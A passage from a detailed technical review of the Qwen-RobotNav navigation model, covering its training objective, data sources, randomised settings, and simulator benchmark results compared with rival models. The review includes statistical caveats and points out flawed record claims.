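The first term compares the predicted path $\hat{W}$ with the correct path $W^{*}$ by squaring the difference in each coordinate, so an error twice as large adds four times as much to the loss. The second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VL}}$, is the usual error for language models, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. The factor $\lambda$ is 1. Navigation examples, which make up 85% of the mixture, use only the first term, and the rest, which are questions and answers about pictures, use only the second.

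The questions and answers in the training data are meant to preserve Qwen3-VL's existing abilities. According to the Qwen team, models trained only on paths tended to become reactive, producing sequences of movements without much general understanding of space. This would be especially harmful for RobotNav because it depends on the meaning of its word labels.

RobotNav predicts a single path and learns by minimising squared error, so, like NavFoM, it may aim for the middle when it could pass an obstacle on either side. The camera images and the command often determine which way to go, and a robot that soon gets a new path can correct its course, so the problem matters most when the robot is already close to the obstacle.

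#### Putting robots and cars on one scale

A car covers far more ground in eight waypoints than an indoor robot does, so without an adjustment, errors on driving examples would outweigh all the others. The Qwen team therefore scales each coordinate by its 99th percentile in each dataset, which puts nearly all values between −1 and 1. When the model is in use, the software multiplies its output by the same factors to recover metres and angles.

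The same output can mean half a metre for a robot and many metres for a car, so anyone who puts RobotNav on a new machine must choose a suitable scale as well as a prompt.

The scale also determines which errors count most. In Zhou and colleagues' model, the factors are 1 m forward, 0.433 m sideways and 2.094 radians (120 degrees) of heading, so a 10 cm error in the forward direction counts as much as a 4.3 cm sideways error or a 12-degree heading error. Giving sideways errors more weight than forward ones makes some sense indoors, where a small sideways error can bring the robot up against a door frame.

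#### Learning rates and computing time

The learning rate sets how far each training step can change the parameters. It peaked at 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the encoder and the language model and at 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the action head. The head had a higher rate because it started untrained, while large changes to the other parts could have damaged what they had already learned. Both rates rose during the first 3% of training and then gradually fell. Zhou and colleagues used a much wider gap, with 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the main model and 10⁻³ for the head.

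Training the 8B model took 2,816 GPU-hours on H100 graphics cards, equivalent to 88 hours on 32 cards, with 256 examples per step. This is modest because most of the computation had already gone into pretraining Qwen3-VL on about 2.2 trillion tokens of text and pictures. At an average budget of 3,072 visual tokens per example, one pass through RobotNav's 15.6 million examples comes to less than 50 billion tokens, or roughly 2% of that. A university group with access to a cluster could repeat the run, though rebuilding the training data would be harder.

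#### Random settings for every example

If the model had always trained with the same budget and the same temporal decay, it might have worked well only with those values, and a planner could not safely change them later. The Qwen team therefore drew new settings at random for every training example:

| Setting | Values during training |
|---|---|
| Token budget B | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Temporal decay $\gamma$ | 1 to 3 |
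| Weight of the front camera | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Floor per picture | 1 to 8 tokens |
| Ceiling per picture | 128 to 256 tokens |
| Choice of moments | random or latest, with equal probability |

The other cameras had their own ranges. The software drew each setting independently, so different examples gave the model different combinations, such as a small budget with a strong preference for recent pictures or a large budget with a weak preference.

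According to the report's abstract, RobotNav is robust to "any inference-time configuration", meaning any settings a user might choose after training. In the method section, the team makes a narrower claim: they expect the model to work with settings inside these ranges and tolerate moderate steps beyond them. The training supports only the narrower claim, because a budget of 500 tokens or a $\gamma$ of 6 would produce sequences of pictures unlike any the model trained on.

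Even inside the ranges, the model was trained less on the effects of the budget and $\gamma$ than one would think from the table, because neither changes anything when an example contains so few pictures that all of them reach the ceiling. With one camera and a ceiling of 256, a budget of 4,096 doesn't shrink any picture until there are more than 16 moments. Zhou and colleagues addressed this by letting the budget fall as low as 1,024 during training, so that more of their examples had too few tokens for every picture to reach the ceiling.

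## What the model was trained on

Qwen-RobotNav was trained on 15.6 million samples, most of which come from simulators. Each navigation sample represents one moment on a route and contains pictures the robot has taken so far, the command, and the eight waypoints it should follow next. One trip to the fridge produces dozens of samples, so the data contains far fewer trips than samples.

The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* breaks the total down as follows:

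| Kind of data | Samples | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Route following | 5.63 million | R2R (1.49 million) and RxR (4.14 million) |
| Going to a point | 0.98 million | Matterport3D and HM3D buildings |
| Object finding | 2.00 million | The same two collections, with some object labels from HM3D-OVON |
| Tracking a person | 1.49 million | EVT-Bench |
| Driving | 3.22 million | OpenScene (3.14 million) and nuScenes (0.08 million) |
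| Generated video | 0.04 million | A text-to-video model |
| Pictures and text | about 2.2 million | Public question-answering sets and reworked navigation data |

These counts don't show exactly how often the model saw each kind of data, because the Qwen team set a separate sampling rate for each dataset. The navigation data totals about 13.4 million samples, compared with 8.02 million for NavFoM, according to Zhang and colleagues.

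### How 3,600 routes became 1.5 million samples

R2R's routes were originally sequences of jumps between viewpoints. In *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (2020), Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues turned them into continuous paths. They moved each viewpoint to the nearest spot where a robot could stand, then computed a walkable path between those spots. About 77% of the routes could be converted. Many of the others crossed holes in the scans or ran into furniture that someone had moved between pictures. A converted route takes about 56 steps, compared with four to six jumps in the original.

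The training split has 10,819 pairs of routes and written instructions in 61 buildings, according to *DREAMWALKER* (2023). Because several instructions describe the same route, the full dataset's 16,844 pairs cover only 5,611 different routes, as *Waypoint Models for Instruction-guided Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2021) reports. The training split therefore probably has about 3,600 different routes. At 56 steps per pair, it has roughly 600,000 steps in total.

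The Qwen team reached 1.49 million samples by making several versions of these moments. It recorded the routes with one camera and with four, altered the look of the images, and had a language model write three new versions of each instruction. These keep the directions but change the sentence structure and replace some landmark names with synonyms. Two camera setups and three wordings would already produce 3.6 million samples, so the team must have kept only some of the combinations. The extra versions prepare the model for different cameras and phrasings but add no new floor plans.

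RxR supplied about 20,000 clips and 4.14 million samples, or roughly 200 per clip. Its routes are longer than R2R's, and its instructions average 120 words and are in English, Hindi and Telugu (*NavMorph*, 2025).

### Points, people and roads

To train the model to reach a given point, the Qwen team generated both easy and hard routes. In 348,000 samples, the robot can walk almost straight to the goal. Another 174,000 have goals up to 6 metres away with furniture in between, and 400,000 have goals 6 to 10 metres away, often in another room. The remaining 62,000 cover simple turning and moving commands.

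The team kept every turn and stop but only 45% of the forward steps, since a model trained mostly on forward steps might turn and stop poorly. The steps get steadily shorter in the last 1.5 metres before a goal, which matters because RobotNav has no separate arrival signal.

The tracking data comes from EVT-Bench. *TrackVLA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this benchmark, which adds simulated people to scanned buildings. Jiazhao Zhang, who co-led the RobotNav project, was joint first author of that paper. The simulated people have random body shapes and clothes, and walk at 1 to 1.5 metres per second. RobotNav trained only on the easiest of the benchmark's three parts, which has 7,257 training episodes and nobody who could be mistaken for the target. The tracking data therefore did not train it to pick out one person from several, as a luggage cart in a busy station would have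 to do.

The driving total also counts multiple versions of the same moment. OpenScene contains about 120 hours of driving at two frames per second (*NAVSIM* (2024)), or 864,000 moments. Even if the Qwen team used all of them, each would appear in more than three samples on average. Besides the camera images, some versions include a route instruction, the car's current motion or its recent path. Others leave these out so that the model can learn to drive without them.

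### Teaching a robot to search

A simulator can easily compute the shortest path to a suitcase because it knows where the suitcase is, but the robot doesn't know. On a shortest path, the robot would pass two open doors and enter the right bedroom, and nothing in its camera images would explain the choice. A model trained on such paths would also have no examples of finding no suitcase in one room and trying the next.

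The Qwen team therefore generated search routes in five steps:

1. The software takes a floor map from the simulator and keeps the largest connected area in which the robot can move.
2. It thins this area to a "skeleton", a network of lines that run midway between the walls and meet at junctions. It then removes short stray branches.
3. It picks a random start and a random end. At each junction the robot takes a random branch, and at a dead end it turns back and tries another, until it reaches the end point.
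4. The software smooths the route into a curve and marks a point every 25 cm.
5. At the end, the robot turns in a random direction, and a vision-language model names a prominent, reachable object in view. If it names a lamp, the command becomes "find and reach the lamp". If it finds nothing suitable, the software discards the route.

*HM3D-OVON* (Yokoyama, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024) supports training on exploration. It compared a smaller model trained on shortest paths with the same model trained on routes that visited unexplored areas until the object was near. With plain imitation, the exploration routes raised the success rate in new buildings from 5.1% to 11.1%. With the best of the four training methods, which added trial-and-error learning, they raised it from 37.7% to 41.3%. One of the four methods showed no gain.

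An earlier project, SPOC, had found that shortest paths worked better. Yokoyama and colleagues suggest that the results differ because SPOC's exploration routes inspected most of the objects in each room, which took many steps, and because its artificial houses were smaller and less cluttered than real ones.

Human searches may make better training data than routes from either method. In *PIRLNav*, Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on human searches beat those trained on shortest paths or automatic exploration. But recording 77,000 human searches took about 2,378 hours, while the Qwen team's software can produce routes without anyone steering.

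Because the robot chooses branches at random and the object is named only afterwards, RobotNav can't learn from these routes that a lamp is more likely to be in a bedroom than in a hallway. It has to get that knowledge from Qwen3-VL or from its other training data. The robot may also have passed a similar lamp earlier, and the published procedure includes no check for this. In such a sample, the "correct" path leads away from an object the robot was told to find. The thorough searching also encourages longer routes, which lower RobotNav's SPL in object search.

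The search routes contain dead ends, but in the route-following data the simulator always moved the robot along the correct path, so the model was never trained to recover from a wrong turn. Yokoyama and colleagues tested a remedy called DAgger, in which the model chooses its own moves and a planner supplies the correct action at every step, even after a mistake. With exploration routes, this raised the success rate from 11.1% to 18.1%. The Qwen team reports no training of this kind.

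### Generated videos and restyled rooms

Scanned buildings are limited in number, and their simulated images look different from real photographs. The Qwen team tried to overcome both problems with generated video.

A language model writes a description of a short video and a matching navigation instruction. The descriptions cover 12 kinds of place, including hospitals and parks, and seven kinds of difficulty, such as crowds or sudden changes of direction. A text-to-video model turns each description into about five seconds of footage from the robot's viewpoint. A vision-language model then removes clips with faults such as a collision, a failure to follow the instruction, or a target who changes into a different person.

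The remaining clips lack a path for RobotNav to learn from, so another model estimates the camera's position and direction in each frame, and software converts these estimates into movement across the floor. A final filter rejects paths with sudden jumps, heavy jitter or almost no movement.

The resulting paths are estimates, whereas the robot's positions in a simulator are known exactly. Distances are especially uncertain, because a small room filmed with one camera can look much the same as a larger room with larger furniture. The videos account for only about 0.3% of the samples, and the team reports no comparison with a model trained without them.

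Restyling affects much more of the data. The team used Qwen-Image-Edit, an image-editing model, to make simulator images look like photographs, with more realistic light and materials. It told the editor to preserve the layout, because the recorded path would be wrong if a doorway moved. The editor works on one image at a time, so a sofa could change slightly between steps, and the team gives no figures for such errors. Any benefit should appear mainly on real robots, since the standard simulator tests use unedited images.

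The team also varied the virtual cameras, placing them 0.5 to 1.5 metres above the floor and changing their field of view. It replayed some routes in steps as short as 5 cm. At 5 cm per step, eight waypoints cover 40 cm instead of the usual 2 metres.

### Reasoning written by another model

About 1.0 million of the 2.2 million samples of pictures and text are general. They include questions about photographs and charts, and exercises in locating a named object. Another 873,000 are about navigation.

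In one example, the command is to go into an open space, take the door on the right and stop just beyond a black doormat. At each of eight points along the route, a vision-language model received up to eight earlier front views, the four current views, the command and the correct next action. It wrote four short texts, one each on the journey so far, the current surroundings, the progress through the command and the reason for the next action. Once the robot is in the open space, the progress text should mark the first part of the command as done and the door and doormat as still to come. Each text became the answer to a separate training question.

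The model that wrote each explanation already had the correct action, so the explanation may be a justification made up afterwards. RobotNav doesn't write such explanations before it plans a path, so any benefit to its steering can only come indirectly, through what the language model learned from them.

The remaining 362,000 samples present journeys as multiple-choice conversations. At each step, the model sees four views and picks one of the possible destinations marked on them. The samples come from older datasets in which the robot jumps between viewpoints. In some of these datasets, it has to follow a dialogue or find a described object.

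Developers disagree on how much of a navigation model's training data should be pictures and text. These make up about 14% of RobotNav's samples and 37% of NavFoM's. In two later models, the share is 26% (*X-Nav Technical Report*, 2026) and 8% (*See What I Need, Dream What I Want*, 2026).

### Familiar sources, new buildings

RobotNav's main benchmarks share their sources with its training data:

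| Benchmark | Training samples from the same source | What the benchmark keeps separate |
|---|---|---|
| R2R | 1.49 million | 61 training buildings and 11 in the unseen split |
| RxR | 4.14 million | Buildings, divided in a similar way |
| EVT-Bench | 1.49 million | 703 training scenes and 101 test scenes, with different simulated people |
| HM3D-OVON | Part of the 2.0 million for object finding | 145 training buildings and 36 test buildings |
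| NAVSIM (driving) | 3.14 million, from OpenScene | About 103,000 training samples and 12,000 test samples |

The Qwen team writes that RobotNav achieved its results "without any task-specific fine-tuning", meaning that they used the same trained model for every test, with no extra training for each one. This doesn't make the tests zero-shot. On R2R, the building should be new to the model, but the model has already trained on more than a million samples with the same style of instruction, kind of scan and step length.

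The Qwen team's report doesn't give enough detail to confirm that every test building was new to RobotNav. R2R splits Matterport3D's 90 buildings into 61 for training, 11 for the unseen split and 18 for a further test set. RobotNav's training data for going to a point and finding objects also comes from Matterport3D, but the team doesn't list which buildings it used. If they included the 11 unseen ones, RobotNav was trained on the same buildings later used to test its route-following. This is unlikely, because researchers normally leave such buildings out, but the report doesn't rule it out. The same uncertainty applies to EVT-Bench, whose test scenes also come from Matterport3D and HM3D.

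The Qwen team also doesn't say which OpenScene recordings it used in its driving data. By contrast, *MORE* (2026), a paper on another driving model, states that no OpenScene test recordings were used for pretraining.

In HM3D-OVON, "unseen" refers to kinds of object. The hardest test split uses 49 kinds that are absent from the benchmark's own training data and unlike anything in it. Some of them may have appeared in RobotNav's training, because a vision-language model that could name anything in view supplied the targets for its search routes. The split is therefore a weaker test of unfamiliar objects for RobotNav than for a model trained only on the benchmark's data.

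RobotNav's closest rivals had similar advantages. *ABot-N0*, for example, describes 1.4 million training samples from HM3D-OVON's 145 training buildings, so shared sources alone don't make comparing the two models unfair. The Qwen team also tested RobotNav on VLNVerse, a route-following benchmark with simulated physics, and AlpaSim, a driving simulator. The published training data includes nothing from either.

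## Simulator tests of following route instructions

The Qwen team reported that, in panoramic tests on the two VLN-CE datasets, the 8B model had a success rate of 76.5% on RxR and 72.1% on R2R. With only a forward camera, the best RobotNav scores were 73.4% on RxR (8B) and 66.9% on R2R (4B). RobotNav led the team's comparison in June 2026, but by less than the text of the team's report suggests, and its lead on R2R lasted about a month.

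### Two datasets with different rules

The unseen split has 1,839 episodes for R2R and 11,006 for RxR, the latter in three languages, according to *Verify then Steer* (2026).

R2R's routes are shortest paths, so a model that guesses the goal and heads straight for it will often follow the right route by accident. RxR's deliberate detours make that less likely. The R2R robot turns in steps of 15 degrees and slides along any obstacle it touches, while the RxR robot turns in steps of 30 degrees and can't slide (*MATCH* (2026)), so it gets stuck if it clips a door frame. The RxR robot also has a radius of 18 cm instead of 10 cm (*SC²-WM* (2026)).

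RobotNav nevertheless does better on RxR than on R2R. RxR's longer instructions may leave less to guess, but they can't be the whole explanation, because DualVLN and StreamVLN did worse on RxR. RobotNav also trained on nearly three times as many samples from RxR as from R2R. ABot-N1's developers give this as the reason RobotNav-4B beat their model on RxR.

Laboratories don't all run the same RxR test. Mistral used only the English instructions, as did Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) in *GlanceNav*. They counted 3,669 English episodes and let the robot turn in 15-degree steps in both datasets. The Qwen team doesn't name the languages it tested, but it probably used English too, because its training data included about 20,000 RxR clips, which matches the size of the English training set.

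### The scores, and two closer rivals

The table gives success rate and SPL in percent on the unseen splits. The figures for later models come from their own papers. RepresentNav is the model in *See What I Need, Dream What I Want*.

| Model | Published | R2R success | R2R SPL | RxR success | RxR SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One camera** | | | | | |
| CorrectNav | August 2025 | 65.1 | 62.3 | 69.3 | 63.3 |
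| DualVLN | December 2025 | 64.3 | 58.5 | 61.4 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | June 2026 | 66.9 | 60.5 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | June 2026 | 65.7 | 59.6 | 73.4 | 63.5 |
| Robostral Navigate | July 2026 | 77.4 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 68.7 |
| GlanceNav | November 2026 | 71.9 | 63.7 | 73.6 | 59.6 |
| **Panoramic** | | | | | |
| NavFoM | September 2025 | 61.7 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 56.2 |
| OmniNav | September 2025 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 73.6 | 62.0 |
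| ABot-N0 | February 2026 | 66.4 | 63.9 | 69.3 | 60.0 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | June 2026 | 69.5 | 63.6 | 75.2 | 65.0 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | June 2026 | 72.1 | 66.6 | 76.5 | 65.7 |
| ABot-N1 (three cameras) | July 2026 | 70.9 | 67.5 | 73.9 | 63.9 |
| RepresentNav | October 2026 | 71.1 | 66.6 | 73.0 | 64.2 |

The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* compares the 8B model's panoramic results with those of ABot-N0 and NavFoM in its discussion. The model beats NavFoM by 10.4 percentage points on R2R and 12.1 on RxR. The discussion leaves out OmniNav, the closest rival, though it appears in the report's results. RobotNav-8B leads OmniNav by 2.6 points on R2R and 2.9 on RxR, and their SPL on R2R differs by half a point. RobotNav-4B ties with OmniNav on R2R success but takes less direct routes. OmniNav is nine months older and, according to Dao and colleagues' comparison, has a smaller language model,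 with 3 billion parameters.

The Qwen team did not include CorrectNav in its results. The team calls DualVLN the strongest single-camera baseline and reports a 12.0-point lead over it on RxR. RobotNav's lead over CorrectNav on RxR is 4.1 points. CorrectNav also has a higher SPL on R2R than either RobotNav model does with one camera, and it stays closer to the described route on RxR, with an nDTW of 75.2 out of 100 against 69.9 for RobotNav-8B.

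RobotNav sometimes reaches the goal but doesn't stop there. On R2R, the panoramic 8B model came within 3 metres of the goal in 78.5% of episodes but stopped there in only 72.1%, a difference of about one episode in sixteen. The lack of a separate arrival signal may contribute, but GlanceNav has an explicit stop action and fails this way slightly more often, so adding a signal might not be enough.

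### How much of a gap could be chance

A success rate is an average over a limited number of episodes, and another set of routes would give a somewhat different figure. If the episodes are independent, the standard error of a success rate $p$ over $n$ episodes is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 72.1% on 1,839 episodes has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the plausible range is roughly 70% to 74%. The standard error of a difference between two models is larger, about 1.5 points on R2R. RobotNav's 10.4-point lead over NavFoM is much larger than that, but its 2.6-point lead over OmniNav could be luck. On the 3,669 English episodes of RxR, the standard error of a difference is about 1 point, so the 2.9-point lead there is more convincing.

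The uncertainty is probably larger. R2R has about three instructions for each route, and all the unseen routes lie in 11 buildings, so one confusing staircase can cause dozens of episodes to fail. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) gives an interval of 36.9% to 44.6% for a small model that scored 40.8% on English RxR. If the episodes were independent, the interval would be about 39% to 42%. The wider interval may also reflect differences between training runs. The same paper found 99 RxR goals that the robot could not reach on the paper's map of the walkable floor, which would limit a perfect model to 97.3%.

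Comparing two models episode by episode would be more precise than comparing averages, because both face the same difficult routes. Dao and colleagues do this for versions of their own model. The Qwen team reports only averages, so nobody else can make this comparison for RobotNav.

### Robostral Navigate points at the floor

Mistral's 8B model, *Robostral Navigate*, overtook RobotNav on R2R in July 2026. It scored 77.4% with one camera, 10.5 points above RobotNav's best single-camera score and 5.3 above its panoramic score. Both gaps are too large to be explained by sampling error. On RxR, it scored 75.1%, which is between RobotNav's single-camera and panoramic scores and too close to either to show which model is better. Mistral groups the panoramic RobotNav with systems that use depth sensors or several cameras, and in one place wrongly says that it uses depth, although RobotNav uses only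 ordinary colour images.

RobotNav expresses its path in metres, whereas Robostral mainly picks a point in the camera image. During training, the correct point is the farthest part of the route still visible in the current image. For "go past the sofa to the fridge", that might be a patch of floor just beyond the sofa. Robostral also predicts which way the robot should face when it gets there. If the next stretch is out of view, for example because the robot has to turn round, it gives a distance and a turn instead, as in about 10% of its training examples. Mistral argues that pointing works across robots with different cameras and sizes, because a point in the image doesn't depend on a robot's scale of movement.

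In the VLN-CE tests, Mistral used the pathfinder built into the Habitat simulator to move the robot to each point the model chose. The pathfinder has an exact map of where the robot can walk, so it can take the shortest way to each point and steer round a chair that the model failed to detect. This probably helps to explain Robostral's high SPL and may also raise its success rate, but Mistral reports no test without the pathfinder. On real robots, a separate network with 121 million parameters does the steering, and the benchmark scores don't measure how well it works.

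Mistral also trained its model differently. The model first learned by imitation from 2.4 million routes in 350,000 simulated scenes, far more places than the Matterport3D buildings used for RobotNav's route-following data. Mistral then used reinforcement learning on 35,000 tasks that the model had not reliably solved before. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks itself, and training strengthens the choices that earned a higher reward.

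The reward depended only on where the robot ended up. It was the negative of the final distance to the goal in metres, with any distance under 2 metres counted as 2. A robot that stopped 7 metres away received −7, while robots that stopped 1.5 and 0.5 metres away both received −2. Moving closer once within 2 metres therefore didn't increase the reward, which encouraged the model to stop.

Reinforcement learning raised Robostral's success rate from 73.4% to 77.4% on R2R and from 71.2% to 75.1% on RxR. It explains only part of the gap on R2R, since Robostral was already 6.5 points ahead of single-camera RobotNav without it. The extra scenes, the pointing method and the pathfinder could each have contributed, but Mistral's results don't separate their effects. The final R2R score may also be slightly inflated. It equals the highest unseen score of the reinforcement-learning run, which suggests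 that Mistral used that score to choose which version to report.

### Learning from wrong turns

GlanceNav gives clearer evidence that a model gains from practising on its own mistakes, because Dao and colleagues report the score after each stage of training. They used only the R2R and English RxR training sets, which total 30,815 episodes. After learning from correct routes alone, their 4B model succeeded on 52.4% of unseen R2R routes.

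They then applied DAgger, which Yokoyama and colleagues had tried for object search. An automatic expert that knew the shortest path corrected the model's moves, and this raised the score to 63.7%.

The last stage, called Counterfactual Rewind, took it to 71.9%. It works on attempts in which the robot approaches the goal and then drifts away:

1. The software detects that the robot is at least 1 metre farther from the goal than at its closest point so far.
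2. After the attempt ends, the software returns the robot to that closest point and restores the model's memory from that moment.
3. The expert takes up to 16 actions, and the model finishes the route.
4. If the new attempt ends better than the old one, training reinforces both the expert's correction and the model's actions after it. If it ends worse, training discourages the model's actions and ignores the expert's.

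Restoring the memory takes little computation because its size is fixed. The model keeps a running summary of the whole route, the four most recent pictures, and a few older ones that changed the summary most. A standard form of reinforcement learning on the same 1,000 instructions reached only 66.8%, although the authors ran each method just once. On RxR, the gap between the two methods was 1.2 points. The authors suggest that the expert's shortest paths may teach the model to skip detours that RxR's instructions require.

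With one camera, GlanceNav beats RobotNav-4B by 5.0 points on R2R and about equals RobotNav-8B on RxR, though it takes less direct routes. It was trained without the driving, tracking and object-search data in RobotNav's 15.6 million samples. RobotNav learned route following only from correct routes, so practice like GlanceNav's would probably improve it too.

### Records that depend on the comparison

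Several later papers claim records that RobotNav-8B had already beaten. *ABot-N1* claims the best R2R success rate, at 70.9%, but its comparison includes RobotNav-4B (69.5%) and omits RobotNav-8B (72.1%). ABot-N1 does beat RobotNav-8B on R2R in SPL and navigation error (3.32 metres against 3.53), using only three cameras.

RepresentNav also claims the R2R record, with 71.1%. It says it chose RobotNav-4B for comparison because the two models are the same size. That is a fair way to compare designs, but it can't establish a record. The paper also leaves out Robostral Navigate. In August 2026, *Embodied-Navigator* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) called 66.2% on R2R state-of-the-art. Its model scored lower than RobotNav-4B did with one camera, even though it used four views and exact depth from the simulator.

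In November 2026, Robostral's 77.4% on R2R was still the highest among single-camera models in these comparisons. Dao and colleagues leave Robostral out of their comparison but list another 8B model, Efficient-VLN, at 73.2% on R2R and 75.6% on RxR. A humanoid-robot project described in the *X-Nav Technical Report* reached 70.5% on R2R but only 60.9% on RxR. The report also says that the best RxR system, Zhou and colleagues' NavGPT-3, now matches the success rate of people following the same instructions.

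General models are catching up with specialised ones. In October 2026, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reported 80% on R2R and 82% on RxR for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had no extra training for navigation. Before the test, the model studied the benchmark's training examples and wrote notes and helper programs for itself. With ten times the usual number of steps, it reached 88% and 90%. Each test had only 100 episodes, so the standard error at 80% is 4 points, and the R2R result with the usual number of steps doesn't clearly beat Robostral's. The paper found the cost and running time impractical for commercial robots, even on simple tasks.

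### VLNVerse tests an unfamiliar benchmark

VLNVerse replaces the simple movement of older tests with a robot body governed by simulated physics. Its detailed instructions describe the route step by step, while its coarse ones state the aim and leave the robot to work out the stages in between. VLNVerse and RobotNav share an author, Gengze Zhou, but RobotNav's published training data includes nothing from the benchmark. This makes VLNVerse a better test than VLN-CE of whether RobotNav's skill at following instructions carries over to new surroundings.

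| Model | Detailed: success | Detailed: SPL | Coarse: success | Coarse: SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVLA-N1 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 16.5 |
| NavFoM | 51.6 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 23.2 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | 62.6 | 56.2 | 41.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | 63.8 | 57.9 | 46.6 | 41.5 |
| RepresentNav | 83.8 | 80.9 | 59.0 | 57.4 |

RobotNav-8B beat NavFoM by 12.2 points on detailed instructions, slightly more than its lead on R2R. The difference in SPL was twice as large because NavFoM took longer routes to the goal. Without step-by-step guidance, RobotNav-8B failed more than half the time.

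RepresentNav trained on about 500,000 VLNVerse samples, which probably explains much of its 20-point lead on that benchmark. The two models were much closer on R2R and RxR, where both had training data. RepresentNav was 1.6 points ahead of RobotNav-4B on R2R and 2.2 points behind it on RxR.

RepresentNav's design may explain some of it. The model starts from the 4B version of Qwen3-VL and adds three image models that specialise in objects, depth and motion. A small network learns which of their internal features are useful in each part of the picture. Before choosing its eight waypoints, RepresentNav also predicts a compact description of what the cameras will capture 0.4 to 1.6 seconds later. In a separate test of navigating to a given point, these additions together raised success from 79.7% to 95.0% and cut the share of episodes with collisions from 40.8% to 13.5%. The paper reports no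 such experiment on VLNVerse, and none without the VLNVerse training data.

### VLN-PE counts falls

VLN-PE runs R2R routes with a simulated robot that can fall over. The Qwen team used the "flash" controller, which separates the choice of path from the mechanics of walking. RobotNav-8B succeeded on 65.5% of routes, 5.1 points more than InternVLA-N1. RobotNav-4B succeeded on 60.3%, about level with InternVLA-N1.

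The 4B RobotNav model fell in 3.8% of episodes and the 8B model in 4.1%, compared with 0.45% for InternVLA-N1. The Qwen team reports these figures but doesn't discuss or explain them. RobotNav may steer closer to obstacles, or its waypoints may not suit the simulated robot well. A fall lowers the success rate no more than stopping in the wrong room does, but a fall in a house could break the robot or hurt someone.

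### What the simulated buildings lack

The *X-Nav Technical Report* describes a benchmark episode as a much narrower task than a real errand. The route is 10 to 15 metres long and stays inside one building. The camera stays at a fixed height and doesn't sway with the robot's steps, and the robot moves exactly as commanded. The images have none of the faults of real sensors, such as motion blur, a dirty lens or dropped frames.

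The same project shows that a model may navigate poorly at a new site. The team scanned an office lobby and tested one of the project's navigation models in a simulated copy. Even after training on a few hundred routes through that lobby, the model stopped within 3 metres of the goal in only 40% of episodes. Adding training examples of how to correct its mistakes there raised this to 80%.

VLN-CE also pauses the simulation while the model computes its next movement, so a model that takes ten seconds can score as well as one that takes a fifth of a second. The rooms have no people in them, so a robot could complete every route without having to give way to anyone.

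## Simulator tests of finding objects and following people

In an object-search test, the robot must find a named object, such as a chair, and stop much closer to it than the 3 metres allowed in route following. *ApexNav* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) counts a search as successful only if the robot stops within 0.2 metres of the goal, and ends each search after 500 steps.

The Qwen team ran three tests of finding objects. MP3D has 2,195 episodes in 11 Matterport3D buildings, with 21 kinds of object. HM3D has six kinds of object, and its v2 version has 1,000 episodes in 36 buildings. HM3D-OVON (open-vocabulary object navigation) has far more kinds of object. Its "seen" split uses 79 object names from the benchmark's training data, its "synonyms" split uses other words for familiar objects, and its "unseen" split uses unfamiliar objects.

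### More objects found, on longer routes

The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* compares RobotNav with NavFoM and ABot-N0 on HM3D-OVON. RobotNav had one forward camera in this test, while ABot-N0 could also see to the sides. The table gives success rates and SPL in percent:

| Model | Seen: success | Synonyms: success | Unseen: success | Seen: SPL | Synonyms: SPL | Unseen: SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
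| NavFoM | 40.1 | 45.4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 32.6 | 31.9 |
| ABot-N0 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 54.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 | 30.5 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | 57.7 | 60.1 | 53.1 | 24.4 | 25.1 | 20.9 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | 56.1 | 57.8 | 51.2 | 28.5 | 28.8 | 24.0 |

RobotNav-4B's clearest lead over ABot-N0 is on synonyms. The seen and unseen splits have 3,000 episodes each, so the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points. ABot-N0's 0.9-point lead on unseen objects is therefore well within chance variation, and RobotNav-4B's 2.4-point lead on seen objects could still be due to chance.

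RobotNav takes much longer routes than ABot-N0 and NavFoM. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of successful searches, which on unseen objects is 0.39 for RobotNav-4B, 0.56 for ABot-N0 and 0.71 for NavFoM. At an efficiency of 0.39, a robot travels about 25 metres to reach an object 10 metres away. Solving additional, difficult searches lowers this average but can't lower SPL, since each success adds to it. RobotNav-4B succeeds more often than NavFoM but has an SPL 11 points lower, so it must be taking longer routes in episodes that both solve, or failing in some that NavFoM solves efficiently.

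The Qwen team attributes this to its exploratory training routes, which it believes also help the model find more objects. The team did not test this explanation by training a version on more direct routes. The routes can't be the only cause, because the 8B model learned from the same ones and its SPL is 3 to 4 points higher.

SPL is also a harsh measure of searching, because no robot could take the shortest path without knowing where the object is. In *Stopwatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a model that received a correct list of the objects in view and its own distance from the goal. After the researchers corrected the scoring, the model succeeded in 91.6% of OVON's unseen episodes, but its SPL was only 48.8%. This doesn't explain why RobotNav's SPL was lower than its rivals', because all of them were scored against the same shortest paths.

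### The claimed record on HM3D v2

RobotNav-4B found the object in 75.6% of episodes on HM3D v2, which the Qwen team calls a new state of the art. The team compares this result with other systems' scores on v1, the older version of the test. It says it used those scores because earlier papers reported only v1 results.

That is wrong. Zhang and colleagues reported 76.2% on v2 for their system ApexNav in April 2025, fourteen months before RobotNav's release. Their paper also lists an earlier v2 result of 58.0% for InstructNav, and v2 scores for three other systems that they ran themselves.

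The table also includes scores from two later papers. *NavProbe* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists Uni-LaViRA alongside its own system, for which it counted any stop within 1 metre as a success. The scores for LightNav-0 and StopWatch come from the StopWatch paper, whose HM3D test has the same numbers of episodes, buildings and objects as v2.

| System | Published | Success (%) | SPL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
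| ApexNav | April 2025 | 76.2 | 38.0 |
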